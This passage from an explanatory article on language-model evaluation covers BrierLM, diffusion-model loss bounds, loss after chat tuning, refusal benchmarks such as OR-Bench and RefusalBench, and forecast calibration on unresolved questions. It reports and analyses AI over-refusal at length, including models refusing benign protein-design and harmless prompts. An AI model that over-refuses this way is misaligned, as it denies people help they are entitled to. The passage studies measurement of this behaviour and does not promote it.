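3. Subtract one point if the two samples match each other.
4. Average the result over many positions in the text.

Each sample matches the real token with probability P(y), which gives the first part. The two samples match each other with probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives the second. The average approaches the true Brier score, and calculating it doesn't require knowing any of the probabilities.

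Each of CALM's vectors represents four tokens, so a score based only on the next token would ignore the other three. Shao and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure for runs of two, three and four tokens, treating each run as one outcome. Their final metric, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the four scores, times 100.

On ordinary models, where both can be calculated, BrierLM followed the loss very closely across models and stages of training. The correlation was −0.966, and the rank correlation was −0.991 (negative because a lower loss is better). This is good evidence that BrierLM measures roughly what perplexity does in ordinary models. The check couldn't include CALM, so it is an assumption that the relationship holds there too.

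BrierLM brings back the tokenizer problem because it counts in tokens, and four long tokens are harder to guess than four short ones. Bits per byte could remove that problem because losses add up along a text, but Brier scores don't add up this way. BrierLM can also be mathematically undefined. A model that keeps repeating the same wrong tokens gets a negative Brier score, and if one of the four scores is negative, the geometric mean requires the fourth root of a negative number.

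### Bounds on the loss of diffusion models

Diffusion language models are an intermediate case. The most common kind, masked diffusion, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, often several at a time. It gives probabilities for each blank based on the tokens already visible. But even ten tokens, filled in one by one, have 3.6 million possible orders, and each gives the text a different probability. The text's overall probability is the average over all these orders, which is infeasible to compute.

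Evaluators usually calculate an upper bound instead. The recipe in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) is to hide a random share t of the tokens, add up the model's loss on the hidden ones, divide by t, and average over many draws. This gives the average loss over the different orders in which the tokens can be revealed, which is never lower than the true loss.

Suppose a text has only two orders, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.025, so the true loss is 3.69 nats. The losses for the two orders are 3.22 and 4.61 nats, and the bound is their average, 3.91 nats.

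This bound proves that the diffusion model beats any rival whose exact loss is above 3.91, but it can't rank the model against a rival with an exact loss of 3.80. That rival looks better, although the diffusion model's true loss is lower. When both models have only a bound, comparing the bounds can't show which model has the lower loss unless they are about equally loose.

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, found a way to check. In practice, large diffusion models usually fill in blanks by a fixed rule, such as starting with the one they are most confident about. Under a fixed rule only one order can produce a given text, so the sum over orders has a single term. Turok and colleagues replay that order, reveal the true token at each step, and add up the losses. On one standard collection of text, the perplexities were:

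| Diffusion model | Bound | Exact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD3-LM, blocks of 4 | 28.23 | 26.97 | 1.26 |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 8 | 29.83 | 27.85 | 1.98 |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 16 | 30.60 | 28.39 | 2.21 |
| MDLM | 31.78 | 29.03 | 2.75 |
| SEDD | 32.68 | 31.51 | 1.17 |

The bounds put all five models in the right order, but this was partly luck. MDLM and SEDD are only 0.90 apart on the bound, and they would have swapped places if their differences had been reversed.

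The error was larger in the comparison with ordinary models. Earlier work had found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much computing power in training to reach the same loss. Using exact losses, Turok and colleagues found that it needs about nine times as much. Ordinary models are still ahead, but more than a third of their apparent advantage came from how loss was measured.

The bound assumes that the model fills in blanks in random order, so the differences in the table reflect both the change of rule and the looseness of the bound. One network has a different perplexity for each rule, so "the perplexity of the model" has no single value unless the rule is specified. The bound is the same whichever rule the model uses, so it can't help anyone choose between rules. Turok and colleagues' method is also limited, because it doesn't cover models that pick blanks at random or revise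 tokens.

Bounds are least reliable for comparing different kinds of model. *SOL* (2026) notes that their tightness seems to vary between kinds of diffusion, and that many generative language models have no valid bound at all. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that perplexity is informative when comparing models of the same kind but may mislead across kinds. At 1.7 billion parameters, uniform-state diffusion beat both masked diffusion and ordinary models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, despite its worse perplexity.

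A common substitute is generative perplexity, in which a fixed outside model scores the diffusion model's text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that this reverses the roles of data and model. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model can improve its score by repeating itself. When Turok and colleagues compared ways of sampling from a small model, generative perplexity agreed with an AI judge of text quality in only one of seven clear cases, while exact perplexity agreed in all seven. With a model of 8 billion parameters, both measures agreed with the judge every time. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) proposes reading generative perplexity together with entropy, a measure of how varied the text is, because the two correspond to the parts of a single distance from the reference text.

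### After conversational tuning

The chat models that most people use do give probabilities, but developers have tuned them to write good replies. The text after a question on a web page may be another question, a joke or an advertisement. A chat model gives a high probability to a helpful answer, so its predictions of what comes next are often wrong.

Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, compared models before and after this tuning and found that it made them worse at predicting plain text, with the newest tuning methods having the largest effect. Their metric measures how much a model compresses text, adjusted for the computation it uses. For Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.176 to 0.160.

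We can convert these scores back into losses if we assume that tuning changed neither the tokenizer nor the amount of computation. Seed-OSS's loss rose 22% with tuning, from 2.61 to 3.20 bits per token, or from 0.63 to 0.78 bits per byte. The untuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters has a loss of 0.77 bits per byte on the same collection of text. The tuned Seed-OSS would therefore rank slightly below a model about one-twentieth its size on bits per byte.

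Usefulness moves in the opposite direction. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) had people grade 17 models on questions of literary and linguistic analysis. The two untuned models came last, far below the tuned versions of the same models, because their answers rarely contained the requested analysis. Prompts and length limits differed between tuned and untuned models, which may explain part of the gap. The two studies cover different models, so they don't show how much loss rises for a given gain in usefulness.

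The average loss also hides where a tuned model has improved. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than the untuned model's. Yet the study's search found 26 specific kinds of text on which the two differed, and the chat version was better on 17 of them. Those 17 included conversational phrases and many features of narrative style, while the untuned model was better at things like source attributions and archival formatting.

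A tuned model's bits per byte still correctly measures how well the model would compress a text, but it no longer indicates how capable the model is. Yuan and colleagues therefore scored untuned versions wherever they could. They had to leave out some prominent models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4, because the developers never released the untuned versions. A safety limit based on loss, like the one Kaplan describes, would have the same problem. It would have to apply to the model before tuning, since otherwise a developer could pass by submitting the chat version, which has a higher loss even though it is more useful.

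## Refusal rates on ambiguous prompts

A refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. It doesn't measure safety on its own, because a model that refuses 30% of prompts could be refusing exactly the dangerous ones or refusing harmless questions about chemistry homework. To measure safety, an evaluator needs to label whether the model should refuse each prompt and whether it did. The evaluator can then count over-refusals, in which the model declines a prompt it should answer, and missed refusals, in which it answers a prompt it should decline.

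A prompt is ambiguous if informed people disagree about whether a model should answer it, or if the right response depends on facts the prompt omits. Such prompts have no agreed label, but computing an error rate requires one. Somebody therefore has to choose a rule for labeling them, and that rule can determine which model looks better.

Suppose a test has 80 clearly benign prompts, 60 clearly harmful ones and 60 disputed ones. Models A and B both refuse all the harmful prompts. Model A also refuses 4 benign and 30 disputed prompts, and model B also refuses 8 benign and 6 disputed ones.

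| How the disputed prompts count | Wrongful refusals, A | Wrongful refusals, B | Harmful prompts refused, A | Harmful prompts refused, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| As benign | 24% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| As harmful | 5% | 10% | 75% | 55% |

Model A has half as many wrongful refusals as model B if the evaluator leaves out the disputed prompts, but more than twice as many if the evaluator counts them as benign.

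A few labels can reverse the ranking. Suppose ten of the 60 disputed prompts count as benign, and each model refuses them at the same rate as the other disputed prompts. Model A then wrongly refuses 9 of 90 benign prompts (4 undisputed and 5 disputed), and model B also refuses 9 (8 undisputed and 1 disputed), so they tie at 10%. If an eleventh disputed prompt counts as benign, model B has the lower rate. Across all possible labelings of the 60 prompts, the rate ranges from 4% to 31% for model A and from 6% to 16% for model B.

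### How much raters disagree

Real test sets can easily contain more than eleven doubtful labels in 200. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabeled a sample of prompts from *WildGuardMix*, a popular collection of prompts with safety labels, 27.5% of the labels changed between harmful and harmless. The sample was deliberately limited to borderline cases on which a strong safety classifier had made mistakes, so ordinary prompts would show less disagreement. But over-refusal tests also consist largely of borderline cases.

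Two or more people labeled 225 of these prompts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were between neighboring points on a four-point scale of harm.

Raters can also agree on which prompts are worse but disagree on where harm begins. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts about disability. One rater's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet these two ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. If a model had to refuse every prompt rated 3 or higher, their ratings would produce very different refusal labels. Agreement was close to chance for some categories, such as pity (a kappa of 0.09).

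Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item, too few to see how opinion divides. *DICES Dataset* (2023) therefore collected about 70 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations and about 120 for each of another 350. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user got back. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, although these groups had only 23 and 25 members.

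If an evaluator picked three people at random from the 96 who had a firm view, most of the three would say "unsafe" about 70% of the time and "safe" about 30%. Two evaluators who each did this would get opposite labels 42% of the time, and neither would have any reason to suspect a problem.

Whether more work would fix this depends on why the raters disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes:

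- Operational failure: the rater misunderstood the task, for example by labeling the user's prompt instead of the model's reply.
- Policy ambiguity: the instructions don't cover the case. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote some.
- Value pluralism: the raters understand both the task and the policy, and have different views of what is harmful.

Operational failures are ordinary noise, since better rater training reduces them. Rewriting the policy removes policy ambiguity but changes the question. No amount of labeling removes value pluralism. Majority voting, the usual practice, treats all three the same way, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that it can silence minority views.

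They also propose a way to tell the causes apart without asking raters to explain themselves. Software checks each text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and fits a simple rule for each rater that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts present. For AI raters, these rules were over 80% accurate. Comparing two rules shows which concepts the raters treat differently, but someone still has to judge whether a difference reflects a mistake or a sincerely held view. Ambiguity and pluralism are also hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means taking a side in a disagreement.

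### OR-Bench and labels by vote

Prompts that look dangerous but aren't are rare in ordinary data. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, set out to produce them in bulk:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each prompt into five milder ones. "How to kill a person" could become a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.
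3. Three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on whether each new prompt was safe, and the majority decided.
4. A model without safety moderation answered the prompts that failed the vote. If its answer was safe, the prompt went into the benchmark after all.

This produced 80,000 supposedly safe prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 that several leading models refused. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts identifies models that answer everything.

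Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, all now old. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard safe prompts. The newest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 13% of them, but also only 62% of the toxic prompts.

One reading is that developers had made models safer mostly by making them over-refuse. An experiment with system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) supports this. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on the toxic prompts and about 55 points on the safe ones. The prompts and their labels were the same in both runs, so the instruction had made the model more cautious in general.

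Labeling errors could also produce part of the correlation. When checked against expert labels, the three voting models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidate prompts were toxic, 1.8% of those passed as safe would be toxic too. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to pick out these toxic prompts, so a cautious model that rightly refused them would appear to be over-refusing.

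The choice of voters also matters. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter but dropped it because it was "overly conservative" and agreed less with the others. They later cite this conservatism as evidence that the benchmark is right about Claude's over-refusal. That evidence isn't independent, because Claude would have voted and answered the same way if its developers had reasonably drawn the line somewhere else. The paper closes by calling refusal "a false binary" and asking for finer definitions.

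### RefusalBench and labels by rule

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, avoided a vote by labeling prompts according to official lists. Their benchmark has 141 prompts about computational protein design, in 47 sets of three. Within a set the task stays the same and only the target protein changes:

- Benign: a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
- Borderline: a protein from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment, or that is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
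- Dual-use: a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest containment or is on the US government's list of dangerous agents.

A separate set of 15 positive controls consists of openly harmful requests with no medical or defensive purpose. Any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of these.

In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Three models, including Llama, refused only one of 75 runs of the positive controls.

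Kimi also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its high rate doesn't mean that it is good at recognizing danger. To measure recognition, the paper uses Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no benign ones scores 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, though it ranked seventh in overall refusals.

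The score still depends on which prompts count as dangerous, and the paper calculates it in two ways:

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Controls refused | J with dual-use prompts | J with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% | 42% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
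| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 Mini is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in one version and far behind in the other. The paper relies on the version with dual-use prompts, in which Gemini ranks eighth. The live leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* sorts by the version with controls, in which Gemini ranks third.

The disagreement arises because the dual-use prompts have no label for whether the model should refuse. They keep a legitimate research setting, and a scientist developing a treatment for a toxin might well send one. An official list can establish that the protein is dangerous, but not that the model should refuse. Counting every refusal as correct assumes the cautious side of the dispute is right. The controls avoid this problem by including only clear cases, so their score doesn't cover the disputed prompts.

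Neither version uses the borderline prompts, of which Claude Opus 4.6 refused 92%, Grok 54% and Gemini 3%. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their data whether these refusals are excessive, because independent experts would have to judge each prompt.

### Partial answers, questions and alternatives

When a prompt is clearly harmful, the reply is easy to label because a reader can see whether the model refused. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labeled 185 replies to harmful requests and agreed on 183 of them.

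Agreement falls when the prompts are less clear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Three of the paper's authors labeled every reply, and any two of them agreed on 90% to 95%. Replies that were hard to label included clarifying questions, corrections of the user's premise, and some help after a statement that the model couldn't do the task. Disagreement on this scale could also matter in the example of models A and B, where the gap in wrongful refusals was only 5 percentage points when the disputed prompts were left out.

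Published grading instructions differ on whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) counts it as one if it withholds the core of what the user wanted. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) doesn't count any substantive answer as a refusal, and counts a garbled reply as one only if it clearly declines. If a user asks for a detailed laboratory procedure and the model explains the general principle but leaves out the quantities, the reply would probably be a refusal under the first set of instructions but not under the second.

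RefusalBench sorts replies into full answers, partial answers, deflections (which the paper calls indirect refusals), direct refusals and non-responses, so a reader can try out different definitions. On the dual-use prompts, two models change places:

| What counts as a refusal | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 27% | 6% |
| Direct refusals and deflections | 42% | 17% |
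| Direct refusals, deflections and partial answers | 63% | 81% |

Gemini looks permissive under the first two definitions and very cautious under the third. Its partial answers could be harmless generalities or nearly complete instructions with a disclaimer, and Weidener and colleagues haven't yet examined their content. Such reversals were rare when they pooled all the prompts, and the ranking of the 19 models was almost the same with and without partial answers (correlation 0.997).

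Even a single paper can define refusal inconsistently. *RefusalBench* counts direct refusals and non-responses as refusals in its methods section, but direct refusals and deflections in its results. A supplement describes the main test as counting all three. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 31%, 42% or 46%, depending on the definition.

Automated graders can add errors of their own. For a follow-up experiment, Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of the three AI models that labeled replies. One replacement classified 58% of its assigned replies as non-responsive, although many of them contained long technical answers. Non-responses counted as refusals, so these labels would have inflated the reported refusal rate. The team noticed the problem by reading some of the replies, and then stopped counting non-responses as refusals in that experiment.

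### Refusals that come from the access route

Developers often run separate classifiers that block some requests and replies, so a refusal may come from a classifier rather than the model. A test through the developer's public interface measures the two together.

Anthropic's models refused far more often than most others in RefusalBench, and 99.8% of their 2,223 refusals cited safety policy. On the positive controls, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a notice that a filter had blocked the content. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the results reflect the access route and can't be attributed to the model alone.

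They also tried four system prompts on five models. The two Anthropic models refused 100% of borderline and dual-use prompts under all four, as one would expect if a filter caused the refusals. The refusal rates of the other three models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because one system prompt included an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with a new model) warns that the model's classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses as a precaution. These classifiers are also more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The model could therefore answer a prompt from one user and refuse the same prompt from another,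 and OpenAI could have intended both results.

A report of a refusal rate should state the access route and type of user, just as a report of perplexity should state the tokenizer. Researchers who test through an ordinary account can't learn how the model treats flagged users. A developer who tests the model without its filters will report fewer refusals than customers experience.

### OpenAI's move to safe completions

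In August 2025, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* described a way of training models that relies less on deciding whether to refuse. To show a weakness of the older method, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the details of a circuit that would ignite a small firework charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question was worded like a technical exercise, but refused outright when they asked for the same information in slightly blunter words. The model was responding to the intent that the wording suggested, although the information would be just as useful to an attacker either way.

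The new method, safe completion, judges the reply. First, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a high level, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Then it practices with a reward:

- Reward = helpfulness × safety, each between 0 and 1

A full answer to a risky question, with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, would get a reward of 0. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1 would get 0.1, and a general explanation with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 1 would get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. A constructive refusal can also get a good reward, because helpfulness includes supporting the user's wider goals.

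To evaluate the result, the OpenAI team sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a model grade four replies to each. The grader sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and gave replies two separate grades:

- Safety is 0 or 1, according to OpenAI's policy for that kind of content.
- Helpfulness runs from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets 1, general safety advice 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4.

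GPT-5, which had the new training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so a more informative comparison is between two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Three to five people compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time, and the other model's 30% of the time. This is good evidence that safe completion made replies more useful without making them less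 safe, at least as ordinary people judge them.

The helpfulness scale largely solves the problem of labeling partial replies, since an alternative or a partial answer gets its own grade. The safety grade still has only two values, so the grader must label every borderline reply safe or unsafe. The human reviewers used a four-point safety scale that included "borderline unsafe" and "borderline safe", but the headline figures split it at the middle into safe and unsafe. The disputed label is therefore now the one given to the reply rather than the prompt. The helpfulness average also covers only the replies graded safe, which can come from different prompts for different models.

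Labeling the reply instead of the prompt does bring the label closer to the harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven models. More than half of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 509 led any model to give a harmful reply, and 18 led all seven to do so. In a sample of 1,050 exchanges, the prompt's label matched two human raters' judgments of the exchange 57% and 61% of the time. Prompt labels are poor predictors of harmful replies, though that doesn't make them wrong, since an exchange may be safe precisely because the model refused.

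### Ambiguous requests in 2026 system cards

Developers usually report refusals on clearly harmful and clearly benign prompts separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Clear cases have become too easy to be informative. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that the model scored 99.78% on violative requests (those that break Anthropic's rules) and refused 0.23% of benign ones. In RefusalBench, the same model refused 32.9% of benign prompts, about 140 times the rate. Both figures could be accurate, because Anthropic's test covers many sensitive topics, whereas RefusalBench covers only protein design and its results include the effects of any filters Anthropic applies to biology. The term "benign refusal rate" doesn't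 indicate these differences.

Perhaps for this reason, developers have added harder tests. One of Anthropic's system cards includes higher-difficulty versions of both the violative and the benign evaluation, and a separate section for "ambiguous context". Keeping ambiguous requests separate prevents them from silently changing the violative and benign rates.

The newer cards also describe behavior that a refusal rate can't capture. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did, such as by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. Asking seems sensible when the right response depends on a missing fact, although a malicious user can lie. A program scoring a single-turn test would have to record the question as a refusal or an answer. In cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests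 much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. A reader can't tell whether that is an improvement without knowing how Anthropic weighs the two errors.

Refusals also interfere with tests of what a model can do. If a model declines a biology question, the evaluator doesn't know whether it could have answered. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's rule of counting such refusals as successes in its tests of dual-use capabilities. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 40 of the others right, its score is 60%. This is a sensible upper bound for a safety test, and OpenAI states the rule openly. But the score would also rise if a new model refused more, and the commentary suggests that this probably explains the few large jumps in Astra's results.

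### Where to draw the line

One objection to this care over disputed prompts is that a deployed system can't abstain. When somebody asks about common shoplifting methods, the model has to reply, and the user either gets the information or doesn't. On this view, a developer has to decide which reply is right, and an evaluation that leaves the label open doesn't help.

The objection is right about deployment, and it exposes a weakness in each substitute for the refusal rate. Youden's J still requires labels. Without the disputed prompts, model A scores 0.95 and model B scores 0.90. The scores are 0.76 and 0.90 if those prompts count as benign, and 0.70 and 0.45 if they count as harmful. The ranking reverses, as it did for wrongful refusals. J is still better than a raw refusal rate because it exposes models that refuse everything, but it can't be used to decide which disputed prompts deserve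 refusal.

Grading harm and helpfulness separately preserves more information, but turning the two grades into a decision requires a value judgment about how to weigh them. OpenAI's formula multiplies them, so a fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5. Someone who cares more about harm could square the safety score, which would give the first reply half the reward of the second.

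Reporting the spread of rater opinion is the most honest option, but it leaves open what to do when 61 people call a conversation unsafe and 35 call it safe. The opinions may also depend on what the raters have just read. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments of what models should do, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Treating such judgments as labels for the prompt seems risky if people form them after seeing a reply.

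For prompts that omit a fact, a developer can sometimes calculate where the line should be. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who ask about shoplifting methods, 990 are shopkeepers or merely curious and 10 are thieves. Refusing fails 990 people, and answering helps 10 thieves. Refusal is the better policy only if helping one thief does more than 99 times as much harm as failing one honest user. That is probably false for shoplifting and could well be true for a dangerous pathogen. The right reply depends on the mix of people asking and on the stakes, neither of which is in the prompt. (The share of raters who call a prompt unsafe can't stand in for the share of thieves, because disagreement about values isn't a probability of harm.)

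Even where people disagree about values, the developer can write and apply a policy. "Wrongful refusal under this policy" then has a definite meaning, provided the policy is clear enough for careful graders to agree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) suggests that policies are often not that clear. On one ambiguous request that touched on vaping, some models refused and others wrote material encouraging people to quit. The paper calls for clearer guidelines for such cases.

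A rate under one company's policy can't be compared with a rate under another's, or even with the same company's rate after its policy changes. OpenAI changed its policy when it introduced safe completions. The old rule was to refuse requests that sought or resembled advice for wrongdoing, while the new rule depends on whether the reply would meaningfully help someone do harm. The new policy allows a general overview of how car thieves operate, which the old one prohibited. A model that kept refusing to give one would now be over-refusing, even though the same behavior used to follow the policy.

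An evaluator can report refusal rates on benign and disputed prompts separately, without deciding for the developer which disputed prompts a model should refuse. Of the two models at the start, model A refuses 5% of benign prompts and 50% of disputed ones, while model B refuses 10% of each. A hospital that wants its staff to get answers to hard questions might prefer model B, and a children's education company might prefer model A.

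## Calibration on questions that never resolve

Refusals are hard to grade when informed people disagree about the right response, but a forecast can't be graded at all while nobody can say whether the event happened.

A forecaster, whether a person or a language model, states the probability of an event. Calibration is agreement between these probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, 30% occur. With f for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't):

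- Calibration: P(y = 1 | f = p) = p, for every probability p that the forecaster uses

Few records contain many forecasts at exactly the same probability, so evaluators group similar forecasts into bins. The binned calibration error compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

- Calibration error = the sum over bins of (forecasts in bin / all forecasts) × |average forecast − share that happened|

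The Brier score doesn't need bins:

- Brier score = the average of (f − y)²

Lower is better here, unlike in the version that Shao and colleagues used for CALM. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Five questions are enough to show both calculations:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | (f − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
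| 5 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.74/5, or 0.148. Two of the three events in the 80% bin happened, a gap of 13 percentage points, and neither of the two events in the 10% bin happened, a gap of 10 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the five forecasts gives a calibration error of 3/5 × 0.133 + 2/5 × 0.10, or 0.12.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave choosing a pope from 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another forecast gives five front-runners 10% each and the others 0.5% each. If a front-runner wins, this forecast is less calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners became pope rather than 10%, but it is more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

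The outcome y appears in all of these formulas. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting website, defines a scoring rule as a function of a prediction and an outcome. Suppose question 3 has no outcome and the software skips it. The Brier score becomes 0.025, which is better than the forecaster could have received if the question had resolved (0.028 for a yes, 0.148 for a no). But the calibration error gets worse, rising from 0.12 to 0.15.

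### Pending, void, conditional and unresolvable

Worst-case bounds make sense for a pending question because it will eventually have an outcome, and one of the possible values will turn out to be the true one. For question 3, the bounds are 0.028 and 0.148.

A void question is one that the organizers have closed without a yes or a no. Metaculus labels a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It labels a question "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, often because one of its assumptions failed. Neither kind counts toward anyone's score.

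Dropping void questions is harmless if they would have resolved yes as often as the rest. Otherwise it changes which forecasts count as calibrated. Suppose the question is whether a regulator's safety figures will be good. They have a 60% chance of being good, but the regulator withholds bad figures half the time, which voids the question. Of 100 questions, 60 resolve yes, 20 resolve no and 20 are void. A forecaster who says 60% is right about the figures, but only a forecast of 75% looks calibrated, because 75% of the scored questions resolve yes.

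Some questions have no clear way to resolve "no", so they can realistically only resolve "yes" or be voided. Metaculus warns that such questions create bad incentives. A forecaster who cares only about the score should answer 100%, however unlikely the event is.

A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first. Metaculus poses these questions in pairs, such as whether unemployment will fall if a law passes and whether it will fall if the law doesn't pass. Once the law passes or fails, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition wasn't met. If the law has a 5% chance of passing, the forecast about its effects has a 95% chance of going unscored. Laws that pass may also differ from those that don't, so good calibration on the laws that pass doesn't guarantee good calibration on the rest.

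One way around this is to ask about combinations of events, which always resolve. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen et al., 2024), a benchmark that regularly asks language models about future events, paired up questions and asked for a probability for every combination of answers. Unfortunately, this is a weak test of the conditional forecast. Suppose a law has a 5% chance of passing, and unemployment would fall with a probability of 80% if it passed. Two forecasters both give the law 5%, but one puts the conditional probability at 80% and the other at 20%. Their probabilities that the law passes and unemployment falls are then 4% and 1%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0009, and it would take about 700 independent questions like this to separate the two reliably.

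Other questions can't resolve as worded. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to define the terms. Those definitions produced an outcome, but for a more precise question than the bettors had answered.

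Better wording can't make every question resolvable. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* asks whether seizing Venezuela's president will weaken international law in a way that causes trouble later. Settling this would require knowing what would have happened without the seizure. A question about human extinction by 2100 can only ever be scored as a no, because nobody would be left to score a yes. A forecaster who says 0% will therefore always beat one who says 10%, whatever the real risk was. Judging such forecasts requires methods that don't use an outcome.

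### The early-resolution trap

Pending questions resolve at different rates, and the answer can determine which ones resolve first. They are therefore more troublesome than they seem, even though an evaluator can leave them out and add them later.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening before 2035, and 30 of them will happen, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Ten have happened so far, and those ten questions have resolved yes. No question has resolved no, because any of the other events could still happen before the deadline.

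On the resolved questions, events with a stated chance of 30% happened 100% of the time. The forecaster looks badly underconfident. A rival who said 90% for every event looks excellent:

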